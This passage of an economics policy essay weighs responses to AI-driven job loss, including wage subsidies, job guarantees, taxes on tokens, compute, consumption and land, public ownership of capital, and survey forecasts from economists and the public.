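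A wage subsidy pays part of a worker's wage so that an employer will keep her. In the fourteen-worker economy, the specialists who insist on a wage of 1 have all lost their jobs by the time AI coordination reaches 0.90, although their work is still worth at least 0.88. A subsidy of 0.12 would save those jobs. At a coordination of 0.99, saving them could require a subsidy of 0.36. The subsidy eventually becomes most of the wage. If a repairer's work is worth 10 cents an hour and the government wants her to earn $10, it has to pay $9.90 of that, almost as much as giving her the same income without a job.

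A job guarantee, under which the government employs anyone who wants work, is much more popular than cash. In a Blue Rose Research poll described by Bruenig (2026), 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. Some people would value the work for its own sake, even if a machine could do it for less. But during a shortage of electricians and builders, the guarantee could keep people in jobs where they are much less useful than they would be in those trades.

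### What happens to tax revenue

All these programs cost money, and many governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Suppose a government taxes only wages, at 25%. The table shows its revenue as the labor share falls, and the tax rate on all other income that would bring revenue back to 15% of national income.

| Labor share | Revenue from the wage tax | Tax needed on other income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% of national income | 0% |
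| 40% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 14.5% |

When the labor share falls from 60% to 20%, a 12.5% tax on the remaining 80% of income closes the revenue gap. That rate is lower than the one workers already pay. A 15% tax on all income would raise the same revenue at every labor share in the table, so a government could adopt it now without predicting how the labor share will change.

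These rates only keep revenue where it was. If a negative income tax cost another 10% of national income, as it does when half the jobs disappear, the tax on other income would have to be 25% instead of 12.5%.

Growth would make government spending easier to fund. If total income grew fivefold while the labor share fell from 60% to 20%, the wage tax alone would raise two-thirds more money, even though its revenue as a share of the economy would fall by two-thirds. The government could then afford everything it used to buy, unless costs such as teachers' pay, pensions or land had risen with total income.

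### Capital, compute and spending

Capital is hard to tax in practice mainly because owners can move it abroad or report their profits in a country with lower taxes. Growiec and colleagues think high capital taxes would often require international cooperation.

One way around this is to tax the use of AI. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge at the point of sale, based on how much AI a customer uses. A country with no AI companies could collect money whenever its residents used a foreign model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists similar American proposals. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo wants a 10% surcharge on the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use. If companies sold $200 billion of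 model use a year, Amodei's levy would raise $6 billion, or about 0.1% of federal revenue.

Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to lose their effect in the long run. In their model, AI software becomes abundant and earns almost nothing, while the income goes to whoever owns the scarce computers and robots. A token tax would still capture some of the income from hardware, because the price of a token also pays for the chips that produce it. But it could miss a company that runs its own models on its own chips and sells only the finished goods.

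A tax on compute would also reach that company, and it would raise the price of the AI that competes with workers. If the tax raised the rent of an AI-hour from $50 to $60, the repairer in the two-good example could charge $12 an hour instead of $10. But once an AI-hour rents for 50 cents, the same 20% increase only raises her hourly rate from 10 cents to 12. And while AI still requires human labor, the tax can hurt workers by making a useful tool, like the radiologist's $20 machine, more expensive.

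Korinek and Lockwood (2026, summarized by Growiec and colleagues) argue for taxing consumption during the transition, because a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage investment. Later, the tax would raise too little revenue if most output went into building more machines. Suppose an owner earns $100 million a year, spends $10 million and reinvests the rest. A 20% tax on her spending collects $2 million, while a 20% tax on her income collects $20 million.

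Land can't move abroad. But natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of income today, so taxing away everything they earn would replace less than half of the revenue lost in the example. The case for a land tax would be stronger if AI drove up rents.

### Owning the machines

A government could also own some of the capital. If the labor share were 20%, a 12.5% stake in all capital would earn it 10% of national income, as much as the 12.5% tax would raise.

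*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) explains that basic income, sovereign wealth funds and "universal basic capital" differ mostly in the control they give citizens over companies. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the state, also has a shareholder's votes and receives dividends wherever a company moves. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares and can vote them without going through the state.

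Politicians can cut the payments from a public fund. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. Individually owned shares would be harder for politicians to cut, but their owners could sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate such shares.

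Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens devices that could shut down the machines they own, so that they could withhold capital as workers now withhold labor. They recognize that this could endanger critical infrastructure. It might not protect anyone either, since a government willing to seize people's shares would probably try to disable the devices first. They also point out that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people, so a stable system of payments may not need anything this drastic.

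Public ownership works as insurance, because shares should pay most when income moves from workers to owners. But somebody has to bear the cost of acquiring them. A government that bought $100 billion of AI shares would have $1 trillion if they rose tenfold, but it would lose $50 billion if they halved, when wages might be doing fine. A fund that held the whole stock market would be safer, since many of the gains from AI could go to the companies that use it. Instead of buying shares, a government could require large companies to hand some over, which would cost it nothing up front but may discourage investment.

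Some AI companies support parts of this agenda. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund and a shift in taxes from labor to capital, according to Axios.

### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect these policies to be needed on a large scale soon. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

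In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs. Economists' 80% range for that share in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%, so even the low end is partial displacement. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth in this scenario.

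These forecasts are less reassuring than they look because the scenario has AI doing "most" tasks, while human-level AI would do all of them, and because participation does not measure pay. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so better AI forecasts alone would not resolve the disagreement about its economic effects.

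The survey also covered six policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives these levels of support:

| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | – |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

In the rapid scenario, economists expected retraining to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, less than a third of the fall they predicted by then. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two points, but that is a poor test of a policy meant to support people whether or not they work. Almost 46% of the economists opposed a tax on compute.

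Martha Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable since generative AI arrived. In Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, growth exceeds 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Both could be right, because Gimbel's team measured the effects of existing AI and Korinek modeled AI that can do every job. David Autor argued in 2024 that AI could help people without elite training do more expert work. That is a reason to invest in skills, but only as long as the work still requires a person.

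### How much warning would there be?

A phased strategy needs time to work, and governments would have that time if Narayanan is right that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. They could watch what happens and expand their programs as needed. Narayanan allows that a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could be an exception, but he doubts that even this would end work overnight.

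But jobs can disappear quickly without a breakthrough. Up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. Firms could adopt AI slowly for years, then quickly cut the jobs it had made unnecessary when a recession begins.

Between April 2025 and May 2026, the research organization RAND ran 26 games in which people from government, business and civil society responded to an economic crisis caused by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nearly every game, players worried that displacement would overwhelm existing safety nets. The games were designed around a crisis, so they can't show how likely one is, but they are a useful test of whether governments would be ready.

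### Policies that suit both outcomes

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied the US budget under several combinations of faster growth, job losses, inequality and a larger capital share, and concluded that policies that work well in all of them would be especially valuable. A modest negative income tax, similar tax rates on wages and capital, and a diversified public fund all seem to meet that standard. They cost relatively little if displacement is partial, and if it is full, the government already has a way to pay people and a source of income that does not depend on wages.

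Bruenig argues that ordinary welfare-state policies can deal with AI. He is largely right about how to pay people, since governments already pay pensions and unemployment benefits. But programs funded by payroll taxes would need a new source of money.

A $20,000 basic income would be a mistake now, because it would require enormous taxes while the economy still needs most of its workers. A heavy compute tax could also do a lot of harm if AI turned out mainly to make people more productive. The worst mistake under partial displacement would be to cut education on the assumption that machines will soon do the work, because a government can raise a tax within a year but can't quickly replace a generation of nurses and engineers it didn't train. Narayanan similarly warns that people who rush to build wealth before their skills become worthless may miss the best time to learn skills that AI makes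 more valuable.

Under full displacement, it would be a serious mistake to rely on retraining, wage subsidies or laws that reserve jobs for licensed people until wage tax revenue had disappeared. By then, the people who needed a new system might have too little political power to get one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanding unemployment insurance in a milder scenario and considering basic income, wealth funds and shared equity if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The order is sensible, but the unemployment rate would miss people who stop looking for work or whose pay collapses. A government could instead expand payments automatically when the share of adults with jobs or the typical worker's pay fell below a set level. It could also raise capital taxes when the share of national income going to workers fell below a set level.
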